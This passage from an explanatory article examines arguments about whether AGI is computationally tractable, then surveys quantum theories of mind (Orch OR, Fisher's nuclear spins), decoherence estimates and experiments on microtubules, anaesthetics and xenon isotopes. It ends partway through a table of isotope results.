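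A computer with the key can work out either label almost instantly, and each dataset has a short program that is always right. A method for AI-by-Learning, as the proof uses the term, would have to learn both. No fast method can do that if the cryptography is sound, but someone who only wants to sort images by brightness doesn't need a method that learns both.

A problem can be intractable in the worst case but easy in particular cases. Choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a target is intractable in general, as far as anyone knows. But if the numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, writing the target in binary gives the solution. Guerzhoy makes the same point with the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together, which is hard in general but easy if no condition mentions more than two items.

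Protein folding is a similar case. Predicting how a chain of amino acids will fold is NP-hard in general, yet Google DeepMind's AlphaFold accurately predicts the shapes of many natural proteins. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* attributes this success to natural proteins being a small, highly structured subset of the possible ones, with a few thousand families of folds.

Human behaviour is highly structured too. Guerzhoy mentions that scenes in the natural world have patterns within patterns, and that people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A proof that human behaviour can't be learned therefore has to use facts about that behaviour. The structure doesn't prove that it can be learned, since a structured distribution can still be hard to learn.

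Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a minimum for the real difficulty, because Ingenia faces a much easier task than real engineers do. Guerzhoy replies that they made the task easier in some ways but harder in another, by requiring a method that can handle any distribution. Because of that added requirement, the difficulty of Ingenia's task cannot be taken as a minimum for the difficulty of the real one.

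### No free lunch

People sometimes argue against AGI from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Roughly, if every possible rule is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen.

The box of switches whose maker tossed a coin for each setting is an example of this. However many settings a learner has seen, every method of guessing what the lamp does at a new setting is right half the time.

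So a method can do better than chance only by favouring some rules over others, a preference called its inductive bias. It will do well if the world follows the favoured rules more often than the others. Convolutional networks, the type that first did well on ImageNet, have a bias suited to photographs. They look for local patterns and treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears, which makes sense because a cat is still a cat in the corner of the picture.

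Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, warns that the theorems are commonly misread. One method can still be better than another for a given problem, even though no method is best for every problem. An AGI has to cope with this world, not the average of all possible worlds. The same restriction applies to people, since a human mind would do no better than a coin toss in a world where every rule was equally likely.

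A poor bias can make a simple rule impossible to learn in practice. *The subset parity learning problem* describes a game in which one player secretly chooses a parity rule, like those in Hirahara's proof, and uses it to label strings of bits. The other player chooses a network and trains it by gradient descent, the usual method of making repeated small adjustments that reduce the error. When the strings are long, the network has almost no chance of learning the rule, whatever its design. Gaussian elimination, however, can usually find the rule for 100-bit strings from little more than 100 examples.

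So current training methods have blind spots, even for rules that another method learns at once. These blind spots matter for AGI only if they cover things that people can do. The one for hidden parity rules probably doesn't matter, because people are also very bad at finding such rules.

A learner also doesn't have to master everything in its data. *Machine Learning and Complexity* (*Computational Complexity*, 2026) introduces a paper about models that give probabilities instead of single answers. If such a model fits the output of a cryptographic random-number generator as well as it can, its predictions have to be nearly uniform. It treats what it cannot compute as random, much as people treat dice rolls.

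### Whether the proof can be repaired

A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that no feasible inductive bias suits it. Guerzhoy considers two shortcuts to such a proof.

One way to defend the proof is to argue that human behaviour is close to arbitrary. Van Rooij has emphasised that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program can generate, which excludes some of the strangest ones. Guerzhoy answers that the remaining distributions still include the cryptographic cases, along with ones full of ungrammatical strings that people would rarely produce.

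The other shortcut is to find an unlearnable part within human behaviour. People with pen and paper can carry out many algorithms, possibly including a hash function, so records of what they do might contain something like the second dataset. But if the records include the written steps, the algorithm may become much easier to learn. If they leave out the steps and the secret key, the task is hopeless, but an AGI wouldn't have to do it because no human onlooker could do it either. Guerzhoy compares it to predicting messages encrypted with a one-time pad (a random key used only once) without access to the pad.

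Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to this critique. Their 2026 article repeats the result without discussing the objection.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is feasible. Perhaps nobody will ever find the right inductive biases. Van Rooij and colleagues also fairly point out that anyone who calls AGI inevitable needs some reason to think the search will succeed in a realistic time. Guerzhoy agrees that no proof of inevitability exists. The rapid progress that companies can point to is evidence about what is likely, but it falls well short of a guarantee.

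### Children and evolution

Children learn human behaviour from examples, so the task can't be intractable for every method. A child observes people in a tiny fraction of all possible situations, and within about twenty years behaves like a person in new ones. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a child's brain runs a learning method that works for human behaviour.

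They could reply that a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has supplied much of what a human mind needs. That is surely true, but it means that children have a good inductive bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including one with the same bias. The inherited part is also limited in size. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, which comes to less than a gigabyte. A genome works only inside a living cell, so this is not the whole inheritance, but it suggests that the starting point is not impossibly large.

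Finding that starting point might still be very hard. Because evolution found it, Guerzhoy doubts that producing such minds is intractable, but evolution had far more time and organisms than any laboratory has. Engineers, however, can study existing brains and use the written record of what people think and do, whereas natural selection acted only through survival and reproduction.

Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two colleagues argued in 2020 that intractability is a problem for evolutionary explanations of cognition too. If they are right, some theories of how minds evolved are wrong or incomplete. But minds did evolve, so any argument that implies they couldn't have has a false premise.

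### AGI without imitation

AI-by-Learning is an imitation task, in which a program scores a point when it does something a person might do. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" as nearly interchangeable, but the usual definitions of AGI concern only human-level ability. An accountant who never makes arithmetic errors, for example, is less human-like than most accountants but better at the job.

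Systems can also reach or pass human level without copying people. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games, and then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Developers of language models now first train a model to imitate human writing, and then reward it when its code passes tests or a proof-checker accepts its proof. The models that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 had learned a great deal from human mathematicians, but they had no human solutions to those problems to imitate.

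Van Rooij and colleagues could restate the theorem with correct behaviour in place of human behaviour. Guerzhoy's objection would still apply, because the correct answers to the problems people care about are also one particular distribution. The restated theorem would still raise a practical difficulty. A computer can check a proof or a game of Go automatically, but it has no comparable way to check a legal strategy or a conversation with a grieving friend, so developers still depend heavily on human examples and judgement for such tasks.

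## How could quantum effects matter to thought, and could they survive in the brain?

Penrose, unlike van Rooij and colleagues, denies that thinking is a form of computation. His Gödelian argument requires uncomputable physics, which he looked for in quantum theory. He and Hameroff then proposed where in the brain this physics might act. Other scientists have proposed that the brain uses quantum effects that standard physics already allows. Most of these proposals require delicate quantum states to last long enough in warm, wet tissue to influence a nerve cell.

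### Superposition, collapse and decoherence

Quantum theory describes a particle by numbers called amplitudes, one for each possible result of a measurement. A particle with amplitudes for two places is in a superposition of both. Squaring the size of an amplitude gives the probability of its result. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so two of them can cancel.

In a standard experiment, a half-silvered mirror gives a photon (a particle of light) two possible routes, and a second such mirror brings the routes together in front of two detectors, A and B. Each route contributes an amplitude of ½ at A. These add up to 1, so the photon always arrives there. At B the amplitudes are ½ and −½, which cancel, so the photon never arrives there. If the photon had taken one route or the other at random, it would have reached B half the time.

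Now suppose the photon disturbs a stray molecule on one of the routes. The molecule's state then depends on the route, and the two amplitudes can no longer cancel. The chance of arriving at B becomes (½)² + (½)² = ½, as if the photon had taken a single route. Physicists call this loss of interference decoherence. The superposition still exists in the photon and molecule together, but measurements of the photon alone can't reveal it.

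Decoherence is extremely fast for large objects. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, gives the example of a tiny grain in a jar of water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. A single collision with a water molecule hardly slows the grain, but it destroys the superposition for all practical purposes because the molecule carries away nearly all the information about where the grain is.

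Measuring a particle in a superposition gives one definite result and leaves the particle in the matching state. This change is called collapse, and it is different from decoherence. The Schrödinger equation, which governs how amplitudes change between measurements, is smooth and deterministic and never produces a sudden, random jump. Measuring devices are also made of quantum particles, so it is unclear why they should cause one. Decoherence explains why nobody sees interference between a live cat and a dead one, but both remain in the equation. Some physicists accept that both results happen, in separate branches of the world. Others, including Penrose, think the equation is incomplete.

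### Quantum chemistry and quantum computing

The brain depends on quantum physics in the sense that all matter does. Without quantum effects, atoms would not hold together and proteins would have no shape. The transistors in a laptop also rely on the quantum behaviour of electrons, yet the laptop does ordinary arithmetic, because each transistor is either on or off. A model of a nerve cell can likewise use measured voltages and reaction rates without tracking superpositions.

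The strong claim is that the brain computes with superpositions, as a quantum computer does. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, systems with two basic states that can be in a superposition of both. Qubits can also be entangled, meaning they share a joint state. For example, two entangled particles can be certain to give opposite results when measured, though neither result is settled in advance. To compute this way, a brain would need qubits, a way to entangle them and protection from decoherence until the computation ended. The result would also have to change what neurons do.

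### Penrose's theory of collapse

Penrose needed a physical process that was neither computable nor merely random. The Schrödinger equation doesn't provide one, because a computer can solve it to any desired accuracy, given enough time. In the standard theory, collapse is random, and randomness doesn't produce mathematical insight. So Penrose proposed that new physics governs collapse.

According to general relativity, mass curves space and time. If an object is in a superposition of two places, Penrose reasons, there must be a superposition of two slightly different curvatures as well. He thinks this is unstable and collapses by itself, without any observer. He calls the process objective reduction. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, estimate the average time it takes as

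τ ≈ ħ/E_G.

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For an object in a superposition of two places, E_G is the energy needed to pull two overlapping copies of it apart against the gravity between them. More mass means a larger E_G and a quicker collapse. A single isolated electron might stay in a superposition for thousands of years or more, while a cat would collapse almost instantly.

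The formula gives the time of collapse but not which alternative survives. Hameroff and Penrose say that in ordinary matter, the random surroundings take part in the collapse and make the result look random. They suggest that in a well-isolated system the choice could follow a non-computable rule. They don't state such a rule, so even an experiment that confirmed the collapse time wouldn't support the claim that the choice is non-computable.

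### Microtubules and conscious moments

Penrose had no good candidate for where in the brain this might happen until Hameroff suggested microtubules. These are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide, usually built from 13 columns of the protein tubulin. They help cells keep their shape, move materials internally and separate chromosomes when they divide. In *Orch OR*, a summary on his website, Hameroff traces his interest to the early 1970s, when he worked in a cancer laboratory and wondered whether the tubes might be tiny computers.

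He had several reasons for choosing them. Microtubules have a regular structure, and because neurons don't divide, the microtubules inside them can last indefinitely. Single-celled animals such as *Paramecium* swim, find food and apparently learn without any synapses, so something inside the cell must control what they do. Hameroff also thinks that anaesthetic gases remove consciousness by acting on tubulin, whereas most research has looked at proteins in the neuron's outer membrane. Finally, microtubules could add a great deal of computing power. If tubulins do switch and compute, a neuron with a billion of them, each switching ten million times a second, could perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, about as many as conventional estimates give for the whole brain.

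The combined theory is called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. In its original form, a conscious moment comes about like this.

1. Signals from other neurons set the states of the tubulins in a neuron's branches and cell body.
2. Many tubulins enter a joint superposition, shielded from their surroundings, and carry out a quantum computation. The superposition spreads to neighbouring neurons through gap junctions, which are small openings between cells.
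3. The superposition grows until it has enough gravitational self-energy to collapse within the time available.
4. It collapses to a single pattern of tubulin states, and this event is a moment of conscious experience.
5. The pattern influences whether the neurons fire and how their synapses change. The cycle then begins again, perhaps 40 times a second.

Objective reduction would also happen in rocks and puddles. Hameroff and Penrose hold that each collapse there comes with a trace of "proto-conscious" experience, without meaning or thought, and that the brain's organisation turns such traces into full consciousness. This link between collapse and experience is an extra assumption, because the formula has no term for experience.

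### The formula for a 25-millisecond event

Electrical rhythms of about 40 cycles a second often accompany consciousness, so Hameroff and Penrose take 25 milliseconds as a typical conscious moment. The calculation below gives a rough estimate of how much tubulin such a moment requires.

1. The superposition needs a self-energy of E_G ≈ ħ/τ = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴)/0.025 ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.
2. Most of a protein's mass is in its atomic nuclei. A carbon nucleus has a mass m of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, and they take its radius r as 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. Displaced by about its own size, it contributes roughly Gm²/r ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, where G is the gravitational constant.
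3. So the superposition must include about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei.
4. A tubulin has the mass of roughly 9,000 carbon atoms, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins.

Hameroff and Penrose's own answer is 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, which is close enough for such a rough estimate. If 0.1% of the billion tubulins in each neuron take part, the event needs 20,000 neurons. That is within the 10,000 to 100,000 that neuroscientists have suggested for groups of neurons that work together.

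The energy in step 1, E_G, is about a trillion times smaller than the typical heat energy of a single molecule at body temperature. Jack Tuszyński and colleagues asked how anything so weak could affect a protein. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G doesn't push anything and only sets how long the superposition lasts. This is a fair answer, but it means gravity does nothing to protect the superposition from heat in the meantime.

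In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose added a version in which superpositions need to last for much less time. Two vibrations of nearly equal frequency produce a slow beat, like two musical notes slightly out of tune. Frequencies of 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz, for example, beat 40 times a second. If the beats correspond to conscious moments, each superposition might have to last only about 10⁻⁸ seconds. But the formula then requires 2.5 million times as much tubulin. They put this at about a billion neurons, or 1% of the brain. That would be enough only if roughly 5% of the tubulins in each neuron took part, rather than 0.1%.

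### Fisher's nuclear spins

The physicist Matthew Fisher asked what in the brain could avoid decoherence. His answer was the spin of an atomic nucleus, which makes the nucleus behave like a tiny magnet. Many nuclei also have an uneven distribution of charge, so the constantly changing electric fields in water disturb them. Nuclei with the smallest non-zero spin, ½, lack this unevenness, so only magnetic fields disturb them. Fisher (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, points out that phosphorus is the only common element in living things, apart from hydrogen, whose nucleus has spin ½. Hu and Wu had already proposed a link between consciousness and spin, according to the review *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019), but Fisher supplied a detailed mechanism.

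1. Cells produce pyrophosphate, which is two linked phosphates, when they break down the energy-carrying molecule ATP. An enzyme then splits it. Before the split, the pyrophosphate has to turn inside the enzyme. In Fisher's model, the amplitudes for turning clockwise and anticlockwise cancel unless the two phosphorus spins are in a state called a singlet, in which they always give opposite results. So the phosphates that come out are entangled.
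2. A free phosphate keeps its spin state for only about a second, because a hydrogen nucleus attaches to it. But six phosphates can join nine calcium ions to form a cluster called a Posner molecule, which contains no hydrogen. Two Posner molecules are entangled if each holds one phosphate from the same pair.
3. Neurons take in Posner molecules along with the surrounding fluid.
4. Two Posner molecules inside a neuron can bind only if their spins are in a suitable joint state, so binding acts as a measurement. The bound molecules then dissolve and release calcium, which makes the neuron pass on more of its chemical signal. If each has an entangled partner in another neuron, what happens in one neuron is correlated with what happens in the other.

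Hydrogen nuclei in the surrounding water would normally disturb the phosphorus spins within about a millisecond. But a Posner molecule tumbles about 10¹¹ times a second, and this averages the disturbances almost to zero. Fisher estimated that the spin states would last about 10⁵ seconds, roughly a day.

Player and Hore (2018), in *Posner qubits*, found that Fisher had left out a stronger disturbance from the other phosphorus nuclei in the same molecule. Including it, they calculated that entanglement between two Posner molecules could last at most 37 minutes. They expect the real figure to be much lower, because dissolved oxygen disturbs the spins, and so does anything that slows the molecule's tumbling, such as sticking to a protein. If the molecule switches between different shapes, the entanglement could disappear within seconds. It would also start spreading from the original pair of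 nuclei to the other ten within about a second.

Still, even a few seconds is thousands of times longer than a nerve impulse. Unlike Orch OR, Fisher's proposal uses standard quantum mechanics, needs no new theory of gravity and doesn't require a protein to be in two places at once. Its weakness is that many chemical steps all have to work. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) concludes that the mechanism might alter reaction rates in the brain's ordinary network but would hardly amount to quantum computing. Nor is the mechanism needed to explain neurons firing together, since ordinary synapses can make them do so.

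### How long a superposition lasts in a microtubule

Tegmark calculated how quickly two kinds of superposition in the brain would decohere. One is a neuron that is both firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so in this superposition they are all both inside and outside the cell. Collisions with other ions or with water molecules would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and the electric pull of nearby ions would destroy it in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Even if firing moved only one ion, the superposition would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

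The other is a microtubule containing a kink, a travelling boundary where the electrical orientation of the tubulins flips. If the kink is in two places at once, it pulls nearby ions differently from each place, and the ions' motion soon carries information about where the kink is. Tegmark found that this destroys the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002), Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accept that neurons can't be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but say Orch OR doesn't need them to be. They object that no version of the theory involves kinks in superposition. They adapted Tegmark's formula to the tubulin states the theory does use, and got a decoherence time about a billion times longer than his.

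| Assumption | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is in superposition | A kink moving along the microtubule | The state of a tubulin |
| Distance between the alternatives | At least 24 nanometres | A few millionths of a nanometre, the size of an atomic nucleus |
| How it affects nearby ions | As a net charge of about 1,000 electrons | As a dipole, with separated positive and negative charge |
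| Distance to the nearest ion | About 26 nanometres | About 14 nanometres |
| Weakening of electric forces by the surroundings | None | Tenfold |
| Decoherence time | About 10⁻¹³ seconds | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |

The distance between the alternatives matters most. In both formulas, halving it doubles the time, and the two distances differ by a factor of about ten million. In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber put distances like Tegmark's into the dipole formula and got about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. So replacing the charge with a dipole lengthens the time roughly a thousandfold, and the much smaller distance accounts for most of the remaining increase.

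Hagan and colleagues are right that a critic should use the theory's own separation, but the ions outside may respond to the electrons as well as the nuclei. In the 2014 version of Orch OR, electrons shift by about a nanometre, which moves nearby nuclei by a few millionths of a nanometre. Using a nanometre in the dipole formula shortens the time about 400,000-fold, to less than a billionth of a second, which is too short even for the version with beats. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that a whole dipole moves, not just some of its electrons.

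The size of the superposition is another problem. Hagan and colleagues used the dipole of a single tubulin, but a 25-millisecond event needs 20 billion tubulins in one joint superposition. In general, disturbing any part of such a state can destroy the whole superposition, which is why Tegmark divided his decoherence time for a single ion by the number of ions in the neuron's superposition. Without strong shielding, a joint state of 20 billion tubulins should therefore decohere much faster than one tubulin.

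Both calculated times are also short compared with processes in the brain. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, which is ten billion times as long as Tegmark's figure for microtubules and 10 to 100 times as long as Hagan and colleagues' figure. The 25-millisecond event requires 250 to 2,500 times as long as Hagan and colleagues calculated.

Hagan and colleagues propose several kinds of protection to make up the difference. Water molecules near a microtubule may line up in order, and a gel of the protein actin may surround bundles of microtubules while they compute. They estimate that if these kept stray ions hundreds of nanometres away, the superposition could last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, which would be long enough. They also suggest that the cell's energy supply could maintain the quantum state, much as pumping energy into a laser does. Tegmark had allowed that the water inside a microtubule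 might be orderly, but he found it hard to believe that the water outside, which fills the whole cell, was orderly too. The longer estimate assumes that the shielding works.

Hagan and colleagues also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, whereas experience suggests the opposite and quantum devices often need extreme cold. Rosa and Faber show that the formula is an approximation that fails near absolute zero, where a different one applies. They accept its use at body temperature, so this objection doesn't rescue Orch OR. Rosa and Faber are sympathetic to quantum theories of the mind, but also conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence. Their own estimates for microtubules are 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, depending on the type of electrical interaction. The estimates vary too widely for any single figure to deserve much trust, but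 none made without special shielding reaches a millisecond.

Tegmark also argues more generally that even if part of the brain could stay in a superposition for a long time, it would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. This argument would apply to Fisher's spins as well. It rules out consciousness as a superposition that includes the neurons. But it doesn't rule out a quantum computation that finishes before its result reaches them, since every quantum computation ends with a measurement. Orch OR and Fisher's proposal both work this way. A reply with the same title as Tegmark's paper, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), defends a theory in which decoherence plays a useful part. That theory avoids the timing problem because it doesn't rely on the effects that quantum computers use.

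### Whether tubulin could act as a qubit

In a 2009 paper, Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues examined a process named after the physicist Herbert Fröhlich, in which energy supplied to a set of vibrating molecules gathers in a single vibration. Hameroff had relied on this process to explain how microtubules could stay coherent. Reimers and colleagues distinguished a weak form, which is not a quantum effect, from two stronger forms that are. They simulated a microtubule as a single line of tubulins and concluded that only the weak form could occur.

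Hameroff and Penrose reply that a microtubule is a tube, not a line, which is a reasonable objection to the model. They cite a two-dimensional simulation in which vibrations peaked where other proteins are known to attach. But ordinary vibrations can also have peaks, so the match doesn't show that either quantum form occurs. Hameroff and Penrose also say that laboratory measurements have superseded both simulations.

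Laura McKemmish, Reimers and colleagues questioned how a tubulin could have two states to switch between. Early accounts of Orch OR described the switch as a change in the protein's shape, controlled by electrons in ring-shaped parts of the molecule. McKemmish and colleagues objected that the electrons in a single ring are spread evenly around it, so they have no two positions to switch between. They added that the only known way to change tubulin's shape is to break down GTP, an energy-carrying molecule similar to ATP, and that doing this throughout the brain's microtubules would need far too much energy and produce far too much heat.

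Hameroff and Penrose concede much of this. They agree that a single ring can't switch, but say the theory always required two or more. They also agree about the heat and admit that their earlier descriptions and illustrations were misleading. In the revised theory, the shape hardly changes. The two states are opposite arrangements of electric charge across many rings or, as they now prefer, opposite directions of electron spin.

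This removes the problem of heat, but the version with spin introduces another. The collapse time depends on how far the nuclei move. A shift in electric charge would move them slightly, but Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge that the effect of spin on the position of the nuclei is "less clear". If reversing the spins leaves the nuclei where they are, E_G is close to zero and the superposition doesn't collapse within any useful time. The spin version therefore still needs an account of how spin would move enough mass.

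Other critics asked whether microtubules matter to consciousness at all. Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland pointed out that people who take colchicine, a gout drug that disrupts microtubules, don't lose consciousness. Hameroff and Penrose reply that the drug doesn't reach the brain from the bloodstream, and that animals given it directly in the brain become severely impaired. Their reply answers the objection but gives little support to Orch OR, because neurons need microtubules to transport materials whether or not Orch OR is true.

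Hameroff has said that Orch OR would be refuted if experiments found no quantum effects in microtubules, or found that anaesthetics don't dampen them. Passing both tests would be far from enough to confirm the theory, because a quantum effect inside one microtubule could be much too brief or too small to join 20,000 neurons in a single superposition.

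## What have experiments found about quantum effects in the brain?

Hameroff said Orch OR needs two findings, quantum effects in microtubules and anaesthetics that dampen them, and laboratories have now reported something like both. Other experiments have compared isotopes in mice, scanned whole brains and looked for signs of gravitational collapse. Most of these experiments test only one of three claims that are easily confused: that a quantum effect occurs, that it changes what neurons do, and that it performs a computation.

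### Photosynthesis and bird navigation

The best-studied quantum effects in living things are outside the brain. In photosynthesis, a pigment absorbs light and the energy travels to a reaction centre. In 2007 Gregory Engel and colleagues fired laser pulses at a pigment complex from green sulphur bacteria, cooled to about −196 °C, and saw the signal oscillate for more than 660 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). They took this to mean that the energy moved through the complex as a wave, and suggested that this might work much like a quantum algorithm searching for the best route.

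Later work revised this. In the 2020 review "Quantum biology revisited", Jianshu Cao and colleagues concluded that the long oscillations come mostly from molecular vibrations, and that superpositions of the pigments' electronic states fade too quickly to aid energy transfer. Neighbouring pigments do share an excitation, though, which is a real quantum effect.

Robins and some other birds can sense the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. The leading explanation begins with blue light moving an electron inside cryptochrome, a protein in the eye. This leaves a radical pair, two molecules with one unpaired electron each. The two electron spins start in a state called a singlet, and magnetic fields make them switch back and forth between that state and others called triplets. Singlets and triplets lead to different chemical products, so the mixture depends on which way the bird is facing.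 In 2021 Jingjing Xu and colleagues showed that purified robin cryptochrome responds to magnetic fields, though they used fields much stronger than the Earth's. The evidence that living birds use cryptochrome this way is good but indirect, such as the finding that weak radio waves can disorient them.

So warmth and water don't rule out every useful quantum effect. But each radical pair undergoes a single reaction, and the nerve cell receives only the average result of a great many reactions. A quantum computation would require a superposition to pass from one pair to the next, and nothing passes it on. In photosynthesis, the electronic superpositions last roughly a ten-billionth as long as a nerve impulse. Ma and Wang add in *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026) that a quantum effect can make an organism more efficient while being unrelated to consciousness.

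### Light in microtubules

In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Hameroff and Penrose, measured how far energy travels through a microtubule after ultraviolet light excites tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin. Excited tryptophan glows for a few nanoseconds, but it stops sooner if the energy reaches a dye molecule. The team attached dye to some of the tubulins and used the amount by which the glow shortened as they added more dye to estimate how far the energy travels.

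Kalra and colleagues estimated 6.6 nanometres in microtubules and 4 in separate tubulins. Adding the anaesthetic etomidate reduced the figure for microtubules to 5.6 nanometres, and adding isoflurane reduced it to 5.8. They ran each measurement three to five times and describe the method as reliable only to an order of magnitude.

In a simulation of ordinary hopping, where energy jumps at random from one amino acid to another, the energy travelled at most 1.5 nanometres. Ma and Wang infer that the energy probably moves as a coherent quantum wave. Kalra and colleagues suggest instead that overlapping electron clouds could make hopping easier than their simulation allows, because it treats each amino acid as a simple dipole, an approximation that fails when two are very close together. The experiment didn't measure coherence, so it can't show whether the energy moved as a wave.

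The 6.6 nanometres is slightly less than the width of one tubulin, but a 25-millisecond event in Orch OR requires 20 billion tubulins in a joint superposition. One ultraviolet photon also carries more than 150 times the typical heat energy of a molecule at body temperature, so this kind of excitation hardly ever happens by chance in the dark inside the skull. Kalra and colleagues themselves think living things are unlikely to use the effect.

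The damping by anaesthetics fits Hameroff's prediction, but the drugs may simply be changing the electrical surroundings of tubulin's amino acids. Computer models suggested that both drugs bind weakly at 16 places on the protein. A better test would compare many anaesthetics and similar molecules that don't cause unconsciousness, to see whether stronger anaesthetics dampen the transfer more and the other molecules dampen it less. According to Ma and Wang, only computer models have shown such a pattern so far.

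In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024) looked for superradiance, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light faster than any of them would alone. They measured the quantum yield, the share of absorbed photons that a sample emits again. The yield was 12.4% for tryptophan in solution, 10.6% for tryptophan in separate tubulins and 17.6% for tryptophan in microtubules. The microtubule figure is the middle of a range because the team had to estimate how much light microtubules scatter. When the team used a wavelength that hardly any other amino acid absorbs, the yields were 11.4%, 10.9% and 14.7%.

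The increase from tubulin to microtubules is what superradiance would produce, but other things could produce it too. If a molecule emits light at rate Γ and loses energy in other ways at rate Γₙ, then

yield = Γ/(Γ + Γₙ).

For the yield to rise from 10.6% to 17.6%, either Γ has to rise by about 80% or Γₙ has to fall by about 44%. Only the rise in Γ would be superradiance. Babcock and colleagues consider a fall in Γₙ unlikely, because going from free tryptophan to tubulin lowered the yield. They did not measure how fast the light came out, which would help to show which rate changed.

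Their most striking numbers come from simulations. In a centriole, a barrel-shaped structure made of 27 microtubules, the brightest state would emit light about 3,600 times as fast as a single tryptophan if the tryptophans were perfectly uniform. When the simulation included random variation about as large as the heat energy at room temperature, the factor fell to about 20.

In the plant protein UVR8, a network of tryptophans has a demonstrated function in detecting ultraviolet light. *A leap in quantum efficiency through light harvesting in photoreceptor UVR8* reports that the outer tryptophans pass energy to a central group that triggers the plant's response, and that this network raises the share of absorbed photons that reach the centre from 35% to 73%. Plants grow in sunlight and can use such a detector, but nobody has shown that neurons have a similar use for tryptophan's response to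 ultraviolet light. Cells emit extremely faint light during some chemical reactions, but Babcock and colleagues say its connection with tryptophan networks is far from clear.

The obvious follow-up is to repeat the yield measurements with anaesthetics present. In October 2026, *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* still listed this as a future experiment, along with replacing particular tryptophans to see whether the extra light disappears.

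Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has reported since 2013 that microtubules resonate at frequencies from thousands to trillions of cycles a second, and that driving these resonances in cultured neurons alters the neurons' firing. These findings would matter for neuroscience if other laboratories confirmed them. But ordinary objects such as wine glasses also resonate, so resonance is not in itself evidence of a superposition.

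### A microtubule drug and anaesthesia in rats

If anaesthetics work partly by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay unconsciousness. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. In each session, they put a rat in a chamber with 4% isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose the ability to turn over when placed on its back. After several sessions with each rat, they injected it with epothilone B, a cancer drug that reaches the brain, and then ran more sessions.

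The rats took 69 seconds longer on average after the drug, and seven of the eight were slower. The researchers who did the timing didn't know which injection a rat had received. Without eight unusual sessions, the difference was smaller but still statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval moved from 37–109 seconds to 13–43 seconds.

The weak point is that every rat had its control sessions first, so a growing tolerance to isoflurane could be mistaken for an effect of the drug. Khan and colleagues used pairs of earlier sessions two days apart to estimate that tolerance added 2.5 seconds a day, or 40 seconds over 16 days. They concluded that it couldn't explain the full 69 seconds.

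That estimate is too uncertain to support the conclusion. A rate of 4.3 seconds a day would account for the entire delay, and it falls within the estimate's confidence interval of −10.5 to 14.5. In four other rats that never received the drug, the time to unconsciousness also rose by 69 seconds between the early and late sessions of a series of about 70 days. After a break of 41 days, the time rose by 4.5 seconds a day in the same four rats. Giving half the rats the drug and the other half a dummy injection over the same period would have avoided the problem.

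There is other evidence that microtubules matter. Ma and Wang report that Li, You and colleagues broadly replicated the effect in mice in 2025, using different microtubule drugs. In *Conscious active inference II*, Michael Wiest, who led the rat study, and a co-author call this a dramatic confirmation. An earlier study of breast cancer patients found that those who had taken microtubule-stabilising drugs needed more opioid painkillers during surgery and had a stronger rise in blood pressure at the first cut, but didn't need significantly more anaesthetic.

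Even if the drug effect is real, it may not involve quantum computation. Neurons transport materials, including proteins that synapses need, along microtubules, so a drug that alters microtubules could change the response to isoflurane by affecting this transport. Khan and colleagues accept that their result may be consistent with classical theories of consciousness, but they count it in favour of the quantum theory because that theory predicted it and the classical theories made no prediction about microtubules. This is a reasonable argument for more experiments on microtubules, but the rat experiment did not measure any quantum effects.

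### Xenon, calcium and lithium isotopes

Xenon is an anaesthetic that hardly reacts chemically. Its isotopes have almost identical chemistry, but only some have nuclear spin. In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 80 male mice into four groups and gave each group a different isotope. Because xenon is a weak anaesthetic, every mouse also breathed 0.5% isoflurane. The table gives the concentration of xenon at which half the mice could no longer turn over.

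| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration needed with isoflurane |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-129 | ½ | 23% ± 7 |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22% ± 5 |
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15% ± 4 |
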